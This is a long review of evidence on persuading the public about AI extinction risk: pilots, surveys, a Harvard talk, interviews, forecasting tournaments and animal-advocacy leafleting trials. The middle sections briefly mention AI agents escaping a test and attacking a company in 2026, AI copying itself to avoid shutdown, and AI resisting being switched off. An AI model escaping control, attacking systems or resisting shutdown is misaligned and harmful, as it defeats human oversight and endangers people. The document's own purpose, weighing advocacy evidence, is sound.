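Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a 2025 pilot that tested something a little closer to a leaflet. One hundred Americans each read one of four short texts. One presented expert opinion, one explained how AI systems can take goals too literally, one used an analogy with an eight-year-old to explain superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and one told a story about gradually losing control. Twenty of the readers were Wilson's friends and relatives, and 80 came from a paid survey panel. Reading the text and answering the questions took about three minutes on average. Wilson believes that only a mass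 movement can win enough time to make advanced AI safe, and had found it hard to get friends and family to take the risk seriously.

Afterwards, 79% said they were at least slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% were more supportive of federal regulation. Of the 25 people who read the superintelligence text, 13 (52%) said they had become moderately or much more concerned.

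Wilson randomly assigned readers in the pilot to one of four texts, all warnings about AI. There was no control group that read something unrelated to AI, so the pilot could only test whether one warning worked better than another. The story about losing control did best, with 68% of its readers moderately or much more concerned. But if the four texts were equally effective, differences this large would still appear in about 18% of studies this size, so the results give little reason to prefer the story.

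Wilson also asked only whether the reading had affected people's concern, not how concerned they were. The possible answers were "less", "no change" and three degrees of "more". A reader who was already worried and wanted to say so would naturally pick one of the "more" answers, as would a relative who wanted to be encouraging. People are also poor judges of how much a text has changed their opinion, particularly if they did not state it beforehand. Georgiadis at least computed the change from two separate answers.

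The pilot's effect size is also misleading. Wilson reports a Cohen's f of 0.228 for concern and interprets it as a moderate impact of the reading. But f measures how much the four groups' averages differ relative to the spread of individual answers, not the effect of reading one of these texts compared with reading none. If all four texts had raised concern by the same amount, however large, f would be zero.

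Wilson paid $125.71 for the 80 panel members, or about $1.57 each, so a control group of another 20 people reading about something else would have cost about $31. Comparing their concern with that of the other readers would have given a very rough estimate of the right quantity, the effect of the reading on concern.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three much larger randomised survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

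This experiment is better evidence than the pilots that a few words about extinction can shift concern, because it compares randomised groups. It is also evidence against the common complaint that talking about extinction draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. A headline is about as much as many people will read of a leaflet, but the participants read theirs on a screen in a survey, rather than being handed it by a stranger on their way to work. Greater concern in a survey also doesn't mean that anyone would go to a meeting.

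### Jobs, children and extinction in one ranking

Campaigners who advise against leading with extinction can cite Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to press governments for AI regulation. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling.

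The method, maximum difference scaling, has people pick the best and worst of four messages. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and seldom as the worst. This forces people to choose, whereas many would call nearly every message important if they rated them one at a time.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, the main audience for a campus stall. Each of the 1,063 participants saw 60 messages, and each message was shown about 3,500 times, so luck is unlikely to explain the ranking of these particular sentences.

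The three extinction messages tested may not represent everything a campaigner might say about extinction. A single message can change the result for a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the score for its theme, while the other two were picked as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme mattered more than framing. That seems right for jobs and children, but a better-worded message about extinction might have done better.

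The test had no control group that saw no message, and nobody signed anything. Respondents predicted what would move them, which people often get wrong. The scores also only compare messages with each other. Suppose that 2% of people would sign a petition without any message, 5% after reading about extinction and 6% after reading about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs, yet it would bring in three extra signatures for every 100 readers. The ranking would be the same if the extinction message put everybody off.

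Concern about jobs may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A volunteer who opens with jobs could therefore have a long, sympathetic conversation with someone who then plans to retrain rather than take political action.

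In the same month as the message test, YouGov's survey for Yahoo found that 53% of respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. If both results are right, many people believe extinction is likely but don't find it a compelling reason to act, so repeating that it is likely won't do much to persuade them to act.

The six themes also left out data centres. Many voters in both parties dislike politicians who support data centres, so a message about one being built nearby might have done better than the one about jobs. It would also have the least to do with extinction, since someone who objects to noise and electricity prices may be happy for the company to build the data centre, and the AI, somewhere else.

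### Whether to open with extinction or with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for starting with nearer harms. People avoid and defend themselves against reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI sound unrealistic to them. They also remember and engage with things they can relate to their own lives, and a child's attachment to a chatbot is easier to relate to than a takeover by machines. All three reasons are plausible, but the message test measured only which sentences people preferred, so it can't show that any of them explains those preferences.

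Campaigns against nuclear weapons may be a counterexample to this argument. Wilson cites them as proof that public fear of an existential danger can force governments to act. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected opinion and policy. They reply that people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions could remember bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

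That answer could soon weaken their own case. They also argue that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which they say explains the strong public reaction to reports of teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had escaped a test and attacked a company. The attack killed nobody and was far less serious than Hiroshima, but it is the kind of concrete story whose absence they blamed for the failure of extinction messages, so the ranking should be run again.

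Some people who favor talking about nearer harms see this as a way to prepare listeners for the topic of extinction. They expect a stranger who first hears about lost jobs, deepfakes or concentrated power to agree, get used to thinking of AI as a problem, and later be more willing to consider extinction. They think starting with the end of humanity gets a blank stare. There is also a worry that people who have heard dire warnings for years may become depressed or cynical and stop listening to warnings about either nearer harms or extinction.

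Someone who spent about a year at PauseAI used to believe that anyone who supported a pause, for whatever reason, would eventually come to worry about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. They changed their mind, partly because recruiting people through other concerns was harder than expected. The organisers of a Facebook group of about 80,000 people who opposed AI-generated art agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Several media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The campaigner concluded that success would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction anyway, and now wants extinction to be central to everything PauseAI does.

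This is one person's experience, and a post in a Facebook group is a poor test of what a volunteer can achieve face to face. The artists may have cared about copyright and seen no reason to join a group with a different aim. If so, their response illustrates the objection that people who care about another AI issue may not want to work on extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues and the PauseAI campaigner could both be right, because the study measured which message makes people most willing to do something about AI in general, while the campaigner was looking for people who would work on extinction in particular.

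Counting how many people stop to talk isn't enough to choose between opening with jobs and opening with extinction. The choice also depends on how many people who stop to talk about jobs come to care about extinction, which none of these studies measured. In a hypothetical example, 40 of every 100 people a volunteer approaches stay to talk when the opening is about jobs, and 15 when it is about extinction. If one in ten of the first group and one in three of the second end up caring about extinction, that makes 4 people from the jobs opening and 5 from the extinction opening. If the rate for the jobs group is one in five instead, the jobs opening leads to 8.

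The best opening also depends on the volunteer's goal. For a petition to regulate AI companies, opening with jobs is probably better on present evidence, since a signature counts the same whatever the signer fears. A group that wants members to stay for at least a year has more reason to mention extinction early, because people who joined over copyright may leave when they discover that most of the meetings are about extinction. Mentioning it early is also more honest. A volunteer who talks about jobs for ten minutes while thinking only of extinction is hiding the reason for the conversation, and may lose the other person's trust when that reason comes out.

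The PauseAI campaigner compromises in practice by combining a current, specific complaint with the risk of extinction. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul, the signs, speeches and a comic sketch gave extinction as a major reason to care. A leafleter could do the same by starting with the summer's hacking incident and saying in the next sentence why it matters for human survival. That would meet the public's preference for concrete events without leaving extinction for a second conversation, which most passers-by will never have.

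## Studies of conversations about AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of spoken outreach about AI risk, whether at tables, in workshops or on doorsteps. A short search can miss a small trial, and a group may have run one without publishing it. The available evidence, none of it from conversations in the street, comes from one lecture audience, a set of interviews with AI researchers, two projects in which forecasters argued for weeks, and a few ratings of a chatbot.

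### An evening at Harvard

Some organisations have had many chances to measure their effect on the public. The AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), a set of training slides for librarians, gives a total of more than 50 workshops and 1,000 library patrons, or around 20 people per workshop, but these figures measure only attendance. The project's public workshops last 90 minutes and, according to its *AI Safety Workshop Series April 27* (2025), include a short talk, live demonstrations of AI and exercises in forecasting the next few years.

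The closest thing to a test is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reports what a Harvard audience thought before and after hearing Nate Soares argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. About 180 people attended the event on 11 March 2026. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares were therefore evaluating their own event.

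In both surveys, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine gave a higher answer the second time, 6 a lower one, and 54 the same one.

Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, three times the change in the average. The average is a better guide here, because the middle answer ranges were 20 points wide and the median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The starting figure of 50% is also doubtful, because it is the midpoint of the middle option, which people often pick when they have no idea.

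The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times as likely if each change had a 29-in-35 chance of being upward as it would be if up and down were equally likely. But a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think is wanted, would produce the same split. These people had just spent an hour listening to the case that AI could cause human extinction when they were asked the question again. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that it can't remove it entirely. They treat a rise in people's confidence, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, as further evidence that beliefs really changed, but people influenced by the mood of the room would also feel more confident.

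Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second. If all of them kept their original opinions, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. It would be lower still if some left because the talk annoyed them.

People who were less familiar with the arguments tended to raise their estimates more, which may be the most useful result for volunteers. The 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, and none lowered theirs. The average rise was 10 points among people with moderate familiarity and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but this group is too small to show much.

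This pattern makes sense, since people who have already heard an argument are less likely to change their minds when they hear it again. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who were surprised by the talk might well have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand, while people who were unmoved might have said they had heard it all before. That alone could make newcomers look easier to persuade.

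The audience was also unrepresentative of the general public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Pollsters who used the same sentence found 70% agreement among American voters in 2023 and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the event, 96% of the audience agreed, an increase of two people in a group of 89. The share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%, or eleven more people, so the event may have strengthened existing support more than it created new support.

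### People who say a conversation changed them

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field and the risks of advanced AI. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations. The researchers could decline, but they hadn't sought a conversation about AI risk, so in that respect they were more like passers-by than the Harvard audience was.

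Gates asked each researcher about their work, and then what excited and worried them about AI. Gates described the previous ten years of progress and asked whether, and when, AI would be able to do every job that people do. Gates then described an imaginary AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers struggle to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will therefore not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. A second argument was that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

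Although this was an interview, the interviewer presented much of the case for concern one step at a time and paused for objections after each, which is roughly what PauseAI recommends for conversations at a table. Researchers were split on both arguments. Some said that companies would test AI systems and catch any problems before release, and others said that people have trouble agreeing on goals too.

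Gates asked 58 of the 97 interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so the share among all 97 is probably lower. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, it would be 25%.

At the end of July, about five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied, an unusually high response rate. Of the 82, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a later analysis, describes the 51% as surprisingly high. Gates's follow-up is the only measurement of the effects of any of these conversations after several months.

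The 51% of researchers who reported "a lasting effect" may include some who came away taking AI risk less seriously, so the figure can't be read as the share who were persuaded. There is a hint of this in the replies, as 45% of the 47 people who had at some point called the first argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. The unconvinced researchers may have enjoyed meeting an idea they hadn't considered, or the conversation may have given them better reasons to reject it. These categories are rough, because one person sorted most of the researchers' statements, without systematic checks.

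Gates also had no comparison group. AI researchers who never heard from Gates may also have revised their beliefs between February and July, as their field changed. The researchers Gates contacted, like the readers in Wilson's pilot, had to judge for themselves how much they had changed and why. Gates's email also asked for permission to publish their transcripts, which reminded them that they were answering Gates.

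Eleven of the people who said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new. The 12 people who did take new actions had not expressed this interest, though Gates hadn't asked all of them. With so few people, this result would happen by chance about one time in six, but it still gives volunteers some reason not to assume that an enthusiastic listener will become a member.

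The makers of a chatbot have collected ratings that are even harder to interpret. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) describes the chatbot, which answers the public's objections to the claim that AI could kill everyone. MikhailSamin had talked with many kinds of people about the danger, from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament, and had learned to listen for the piece of information each person was missing. The chatbot is meant to automate this. Users enter their age, profession and a question or counterargument, and it tries to tailor its reply to them.

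The chatbot then asks how helpful the reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which runs the chatbot, concludes on its website that users moved "nearly halfway toward having their minds completely changed".

The scores may not show whether the chatbot changed people's minds, because the two ends of the scale measure different things. Someone who found a reply clear and informative but disagreed with all of it might give it a 5. Someone who already expected AI to kill everyone might give it a 0 because they already agreed, and MikhailSamin thinks most of the zeros came from such people. The 24 people were also a tiny, selected share of the public. The fund says that its best advertisements get about 5% of viewers to click, so at least 95% never reach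 the chatbot.

The comments collected in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* are more informative than the ratings. One reader felt that the site was meant to convince them of something and became guarded before typing anything. They suggested asking people about their beliefs before questioning those beliefs. Someone who works on a similar chatbot at AISafety.info, a reference site, replied that their team hadn't managed to get theirs to show curiosity about its users.

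Another reader told MikhailSamin's chatbot that humanity was probably playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded, and that this was a very dumb idea and we should stop. The chatbot argued that all six were loaded. A volunteer with strong views could easily make the same mistake by debating the exact odds of doom for ten minutes with someone who was ready to sign the petition.

A third reader wondered whether chatbots would be just as good at convincing people that AI is *not* a big risk. That would be worth testing, because if the same chatbot could move people equally far in either direction, its success would reflect its skill more than the strength of the argument. MikhailSamin welcomed another suggestion, to ask users the same question before and after the chat. Random assignment would be better still, and it's feasible, since *Dialogues with large language models reduce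 conspiracy beliefs* belongs to a line of experiments on chatbots and false beliefs.

### Forecasters who argued for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, has come close to testing whether eighty hours is enough to change a sceptic's mind about extinction if five minutes isn't.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. In it, specialists and skilled generalists known as superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Still, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

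Critics thought the tournament was a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions probably isn't enough to absorb them. One participant who worried about AI admitted spending so much time on LessWrong that they had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype, and they arrived unprepared to explain why they disagreed. Many volunteers probably have the same problem, because they have heard the argument so often from friends that they no longer notice which steps a stranger would question.

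The institute responded to these objections with a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. It also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and others in effective altruism. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this the most important century, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Everyone debated on a private forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. A moderator usually sat in, and participants had to summarise each other's views. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the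 median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Among the sceptics, the median estimate was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. Among the concerned participants, it started at 25% and ended at 20%.

Some of that small movement had causes other than the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take notice. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments or society were responding better than expected. One of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, which was the only reason that sounds like something learned from an argument. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and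 one more corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the two sides still disagreed. They found moderate evidence against the simplest, that the sides hadn't engaged enough or had misunderstood each other. Participants could summarise the opposing arguments well but still rejected them.

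Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the gap. Participants and staff suggested about 250 events that could happen by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best suggestions was that METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap, on average.

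The two groups' estimates were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a huge fall in population or wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

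The two groups also had a more basic disagreement about what counts as a good reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. PauseAI's sample speech is an argument with several steps, so a listener who thinks like the sceptics may follow every step, repeat it accurately and remain unpersuaded. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates, which is another reason for volunteers to mention the hacking incident of 2026.

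Both groups also said they would change their views considerably if their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted person's change of mind suggests that important new information has appeared. A volunteer on the street is a stranger, so the volunteer's opinion does not give people the same reason to change their views.

### Why the results seem to conflict, and who resembles a passer-by

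Half of the researchers in Gates's study reported a lasting effect from one interview, while 80 hours of work moved the median sceptic by only 0.02 percentage points. Much of this conflict disappears when the same measure is applied to both. Fifteen of the 22 forecasters (68%) changed their estimates during the project for some reason other than a typo, so a majority might well have said that their beliefs had changed if the institute had emailed them Gates's question. If Gates had collected probabilities before and after each interview, the increases and decreases might have cancelled out, as they nearly did among the sceptics.

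Researchers who have worked on studies with their scientific opponents give similarly mixed accounts. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone had shifted their beliefs, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated", whereas Gates's email offered only yes or no as answers.

The choice of scale also matters. In percentage points, the concerned group's median fell 250 times as far as the sceptics' median rose, but in relative terms each changed by a fifth. The answer ranges used at Harvard would not have shown the sceptics' change, because 0.10% and 0.12% are both "under 5%". Most people have little feel for such small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was either 5% or one in 15 million, depending on how they put the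 question.

People who give a low probability may still support what volunteers want. One sceptic told the institute that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response to a 1% chance of most people dying should be the same as to a 25% chance. PauseAI might get a signature from someone like that without raising their estimate. None of these studies asked people whether they would support a pause, which is closer to volunteers' goal than a higher estimate is.

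Some of the conflict is probably real, though, and prior knowledge is the most likely cause. The institute picked its sceptics because they held a low estimate and could defend it. Most had already spent months on the question, and good forecasters have learned not to change their estimates sharply after hearing one more argument. Many of the researchers in Gates's study were hearing at least part of the argument for the first time, since only 41% had heard of AI alignment. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* finds tentative signs that newcomers were more likely to report a lasting effect, which agrees with the Harvard result. Both findings are weak, but they have different flaws, so their agreement is still some evidence that prior knowledge matters.

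The participants also had different incentives. An AI researcher who accepts the argument may have to consider changing jobs, which is a reason to resist it. A superforecaster cares about being accurate. A passer-by can agree with a volunteer and then forget about it without consequence, so agreement at a stall deserves less weight than the same words from a researcher or a superforecaster.

None of these groups is a good match for passers-by. The researchers in Gates's study are the closest in how the conversation began, because someone else chose them and raised the subject, but they knew far more about AI than most people do. The 15 newcomers at Harvard are the closest in what they knew, but they had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction. Chatbot users had also chosen to take part, by clicking on a link. The sceptical forecasters are the worst match, resembling only the occasional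 stranger who has thought hard about AI risk and rejected it. A volunteer who meets such a stranger should probably move on after a few minutes.

The typical passer-by, with a vague worry and no settled view, is therefore likely to change their view more than a forecaster does, at least on the day. But the newcomers at Harvard had an hour with a professional advocate, while a volunteer may have two minutes with a passer-by. Kestin and Soares never contacted their audience again, so nobody knows how much of the 12-point rise lasted a week.

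## Trials of leaflets in animal advocacy and elections

Animal advocates have followed up with people who took their leaflets, which no AI safety group appears to have done. They leaflet mostly on college campuses, where PauseAI also prefers to leaflet. They say a few words, such as "Info to help animals", and offer a booklet with 5 to 20 pages on factory farming and eating less meat or none. Greig (2017) writes in *Leafleting Intervention Report*, a review for Animal Charity Evaluators, that the American group Vegan Outreach reported handing out almost 3 million booklets a year in 2015. If one recipient in fifty gave up meat, that would be about 60,000 people a year.

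### One student in fifty

The figure of one in fifty comes from a survey by two American charities, Farm Sanctuary and The Humane League. In the autumn of 2012 they handed out thousands of leaflets at two large state universities, and two months later they returned to ask students what they ate. Faunalytics' *The Powerful Impact Of College Leafleting* reports that 2% of the students who had received a leaflet had become vegetarian or pescatarian. Between 6% and 12%, depending on the food, had cut down considerably. *Farm Sanctuary’s Leafleting Research*, a post on a local advocacy group's website, welcomed the result as confirmation of a "long-standing hunch" but warned that the study was small.

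Hennessy (2016), in *The Impact of Information on Animal Product Consumption*, reports that the survey included 403 leafleted students and corrects the charities' arithmetic. About seven of those students (1.7%, or 1 in 59) said they went vegetarian because of the leaflet.

The main problem was the lack of a comparison group, which a larger survey would not have solved. Hennessy's own experiment at the University of Illinois, three years later, gives an idea of how often diets change without a leaflet. 170 students who received no leaflet answered the same questions about food twice, about three weeks apart. Eight of them (4.7%) went from eating meat at least one day a week to eating none, a change that an advocate could have credited to a leaflet if they had received one in between. None of the eight had eaten meat on more than three days in the first week, so they may just have had a week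 without it.

Surveys like this also encourage people to give the answers they think the questioner wants. In 2015 Vegan Outreach put stickers on 5,000 booklets offering a gift certificate for completing a two-part survey. Norris, who runs Vegan Outreach, reports in *Leafleting and Booklet Effectiveness (Archive)* that 88 people answered the first part and that about half of them now wanted to eat fewer mammals and birds. Norris found this encouraging, but 40% of those who ate dairy products also wanted to eat less of them, although the booklet did not discuss the treatment of dairy cows. Many of these people were probably already inclined to eat fewer animal products, or were telling a vegan group what they thought it wanted to hear.

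In 2013 The Humane League compared how much people changed their diets after seeing each of two leaflets, *Something Better* and *Compassionate Choices*. Peacock and Sethu (2017) reanalysed the data for the charity in *Which Leaflet is More Effective* and agreed that the results favoured *Something Better*. But they noted that the study had no control group and relied on people's own accounts of their diets, and they said activists must not base their strategy on it alone.

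### Remembered leaflets and random assignment

Animal Charity Evaluators tried to supply the missing comparison in autumn 2013. Volunteers at colleges in the United States and Canada gave some students a vegan leaflet and others a leaflet about puppy mills (large commercial dog breeders). About two months later, surveyors offered passers-by a small treat for answering questions about food, then showed them pictures of the leaflets. The organization planned to group respondents by which leaflet they said they had received.

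Sorting people by whether they remember a leaflet undoes the benefit of random assignment, as *Upcoming Studies on Veg Advocacy* warned about a survey of this design. Suppose volunteers leaflet 1,000 students, 100 of whom are already trying to eat less meat, and the leaflet has no effect on anyone. Two months later, half of those 100 remember it because the subject interests them, and a tenth of the other 900 remember it too. Of the 140 students who remember the leaflet, 50 (36%) are trying to eat less meat, compared with 50 (6%) of the 860 who don't. The leaflet therefore appears to have made students six times as likely to be trying to eat less meat.

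Too few students remembered the puppy-mill leaflet, so, according to Hennessy, the researchers compared 123 people who remembered a vegan leaflet with 477 others. Faunalytics' *Leafleting Outreach Study (Fall 2013)* adds that some respondents claimed to have received a leaflet that did not exist. This comparison can't support even the researchers' modest conclusion that leaflets may lead a few people to stop eating meat, or one kind of meat, but don't get others to eat less of it.

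The Humane League then ran a randomized trial. It surveyed students at several colleges about what they ate and gave most of them a leaflet with one of four appeals: go vegan, go vegetarian, eat less meat, or "cut out or cut back on" animal products. A control group received nothing. When the charity surveyed the students again two to four months later, the control group had reduced its consumption of animal products by more than the leafleted groups had.

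This doesn't show that leaflets make people eat more meat. Only 57 people in the control group answered the second survey, against more than 500 in the leafleted groups, so chance could easily shift the comparison by a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. More than half of the 1,456 students who took the first survey didn't take the second. Norris rightly objects that students who stop to fill in a survey may differ from those who take a leaflet on the way to class, but that is a reason to doubt good results from such trials as well as bad ones.

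Hennessy's experiment at Illinois in the spring of 2016 was more careful. The researchers gave 694 people on the main quad a cookie or cupcake for answering questions about their diets. They then randomly gave 344 of them one of two leaflets, one mostly about why to go vegetarian and the other mostly about how, and gave the other 350 nothing. Three weeks later, 157 of the people who got leaflets and 170 of the others answered a second survey by email.

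People who received the "why" leaflet ate meat on an average of 4.86 days a week, compared with 5.01 days for the "how" leaflet and 4.85 for the control group. Hennessy found no significant difference on any of ten outcomes. Two people in the leaflet groups had apparently become vegetarian, compared with eight in the control group. Two people in the leaflet groups, and nobody in the control group, said that taking part had made them less likely to go vegetarian. These counts are too small to mean much in either direction.

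The leaflets didn't measurably change opinions either, but there was little room for improvement. At the second survey, 90% of all participants believed that cows feel pain and pleasure, and 93% thought it important to treat them humanely. Most of the participants ate meat on most days. Volunteers who talk about AI similarly meet people who are worried but don't act.

Hennessy's study was also far too small to detect a realistic effect. It could reliably detect a change only if the leaflets cut meat-eating by an average of at least 0.9 days a week. If one recipient in ten gave up meat on one day a week, which advocates would consider a very good result, a trial would need about 7,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Detecting a rise in the share of vegetarians from 10% to 11% would require about 14,100 per group.

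Hennessy also tested how well people remembered the leaflets. Of the 151 leafleted people who answered, 87 said they had not received a leaflet, 23 were unsure, and 41 picked out the right cover. If Hennessy had sorted people by memory, as the 2013 study did, more than half of the leafleted people would have ended up in the control group.

That weakness also affects the Dutch student trial, which *The Effectiveness of Leafletting on Reducing the Consumption of Animal Products* (Flens, Moleman and de Rooy, 2018) describes as randomised. In February 2016, volunteers handed out 2,500 leaflets in three days at a college in Rotterdam. Six weeks later, other volunteers surveyed 326 students there. After exclusions, Flens and colleagues compared 52 who remembered the leaflet with 200 who said they hadn't received one. The leaflets were enough for 7% of the college's students, yet 21% of this sample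 remembered getting one. The surveyors may have stood in the same busy places as the leafleters, or some students may have been remembering a different leaflet.

The two groups reported almost the same changes in how much chicken, beef, pork, eggs and dairy they ate. The students who remembered the leaflet had increased the amount of fish they ate somewhat more than the others had. The largest difference in the study was that they had also increased how much coffee and tea they drank. Flens and colleagues had included coffee and tea only to disguise the purpose of the survey, and a vegan leaflet is unlikely to have affected them. Chance and selection can produce such differences when researchers compare 14 kinds of food. Some students described themselves as vegan but said they had recently been eating more cheese or pork, so Flens and colleagues threw out the answers about diet labels.

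Two of the three researchers came from a vegan organisation that had taken up leafleting in 2016, and the third from an animal rights group that had done the same. They therefore had no obvious reason to want a null result. They advised activists to hand out fewer leaflets and have better conversations, for instance at tables, and to collect email addresses so they could follow up. They also said they knew of no kind of animal activism that had shown a large effect in a randomised trial.

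### Six trials combined

In 2017 Greig pooled six studies. Four were the 2013 campus study, the Humane League trial with the 57 controls, Hennessy's study and the Dutch one. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Summary of Randomized Controlled Field Trials Particularly Relevant to Farmed Animal Advocacy* describes the other two. In one, the Humane League tested eight versions of a leaflet on people at a touring music festival, where 3,233 answered a first survey and 577 a second. In the other, the charity Animal Equality studied 769 students in Madrid.

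Pooling gives more weight to more precise studies and produces a combined estimate with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Greig measured the effects in standard deviations but notes that, for these foods, they are close to percentage changes in consumption.

| Food | Largest cut within the interval | Largest increase within the interval |
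|---|---|---|
| Red meat | 3% | 14% |
| Poultry | 7% | 16% |
| Fish | 12% | 10% |
| Eggs | 10% | 7% |
| Dairy | 7% | 11% |

Every interval includes zero, so the leaflets may have had no effect. The interval for poultry consumption runs from a 7% decrease to a 16% increase. The estimate for the share of people eating a vegetarian diet is equally imprecise.

Greig judged that all six trials had a serious risk of at least one kind of bias, such as bias from a high dropout rate. Greig also worried about publication bias, because organisations that support leafleting seem to have funded all the trials and had some reason to hold back disappointing results. The Spanish study took several years to appear. In its public account, Animal Equality reports that 10.2% of participants intended to try a vegetarian diet in the following year, and that those who had read for more than five minutes ate less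 meat. But people often don't act on their intentions, and those who already cared about animals probably read for longer.

Greig concluded that the trials supported spending on leaflets "very poorly (if at all)" and even moved slightly towards thinking that leaflets increase meat-eating in the short term. The first conclusion is sound, but the evidence for the second is weak. Most of the likely biases would make leaflets look more effective than they are, so their true effect is probably no better than the estimates. However, the estimates are barely distinguishable from zero, and in two of the six studies, who counted as leafleted depended on people's memories.

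### 28,000 booklets and 400 readers

Vegan Outreach had meanwhile been using a different estimate, that one person adopted a mostly vegan diet for every 75 booklets read. It calculated this from a 2016 study in which it paid people online to read one of four booklets and followed up after three to five months. In *Some Thoughts About Vegan Outreach’s Leaflet Study*, Animal Charity Evaluators found merits in the work but pointed out that it had no control group. In a smaller online test, Vegan Outreach (2014) had a control group read a booklet about immigration, and found no statistically significant effect on diet.

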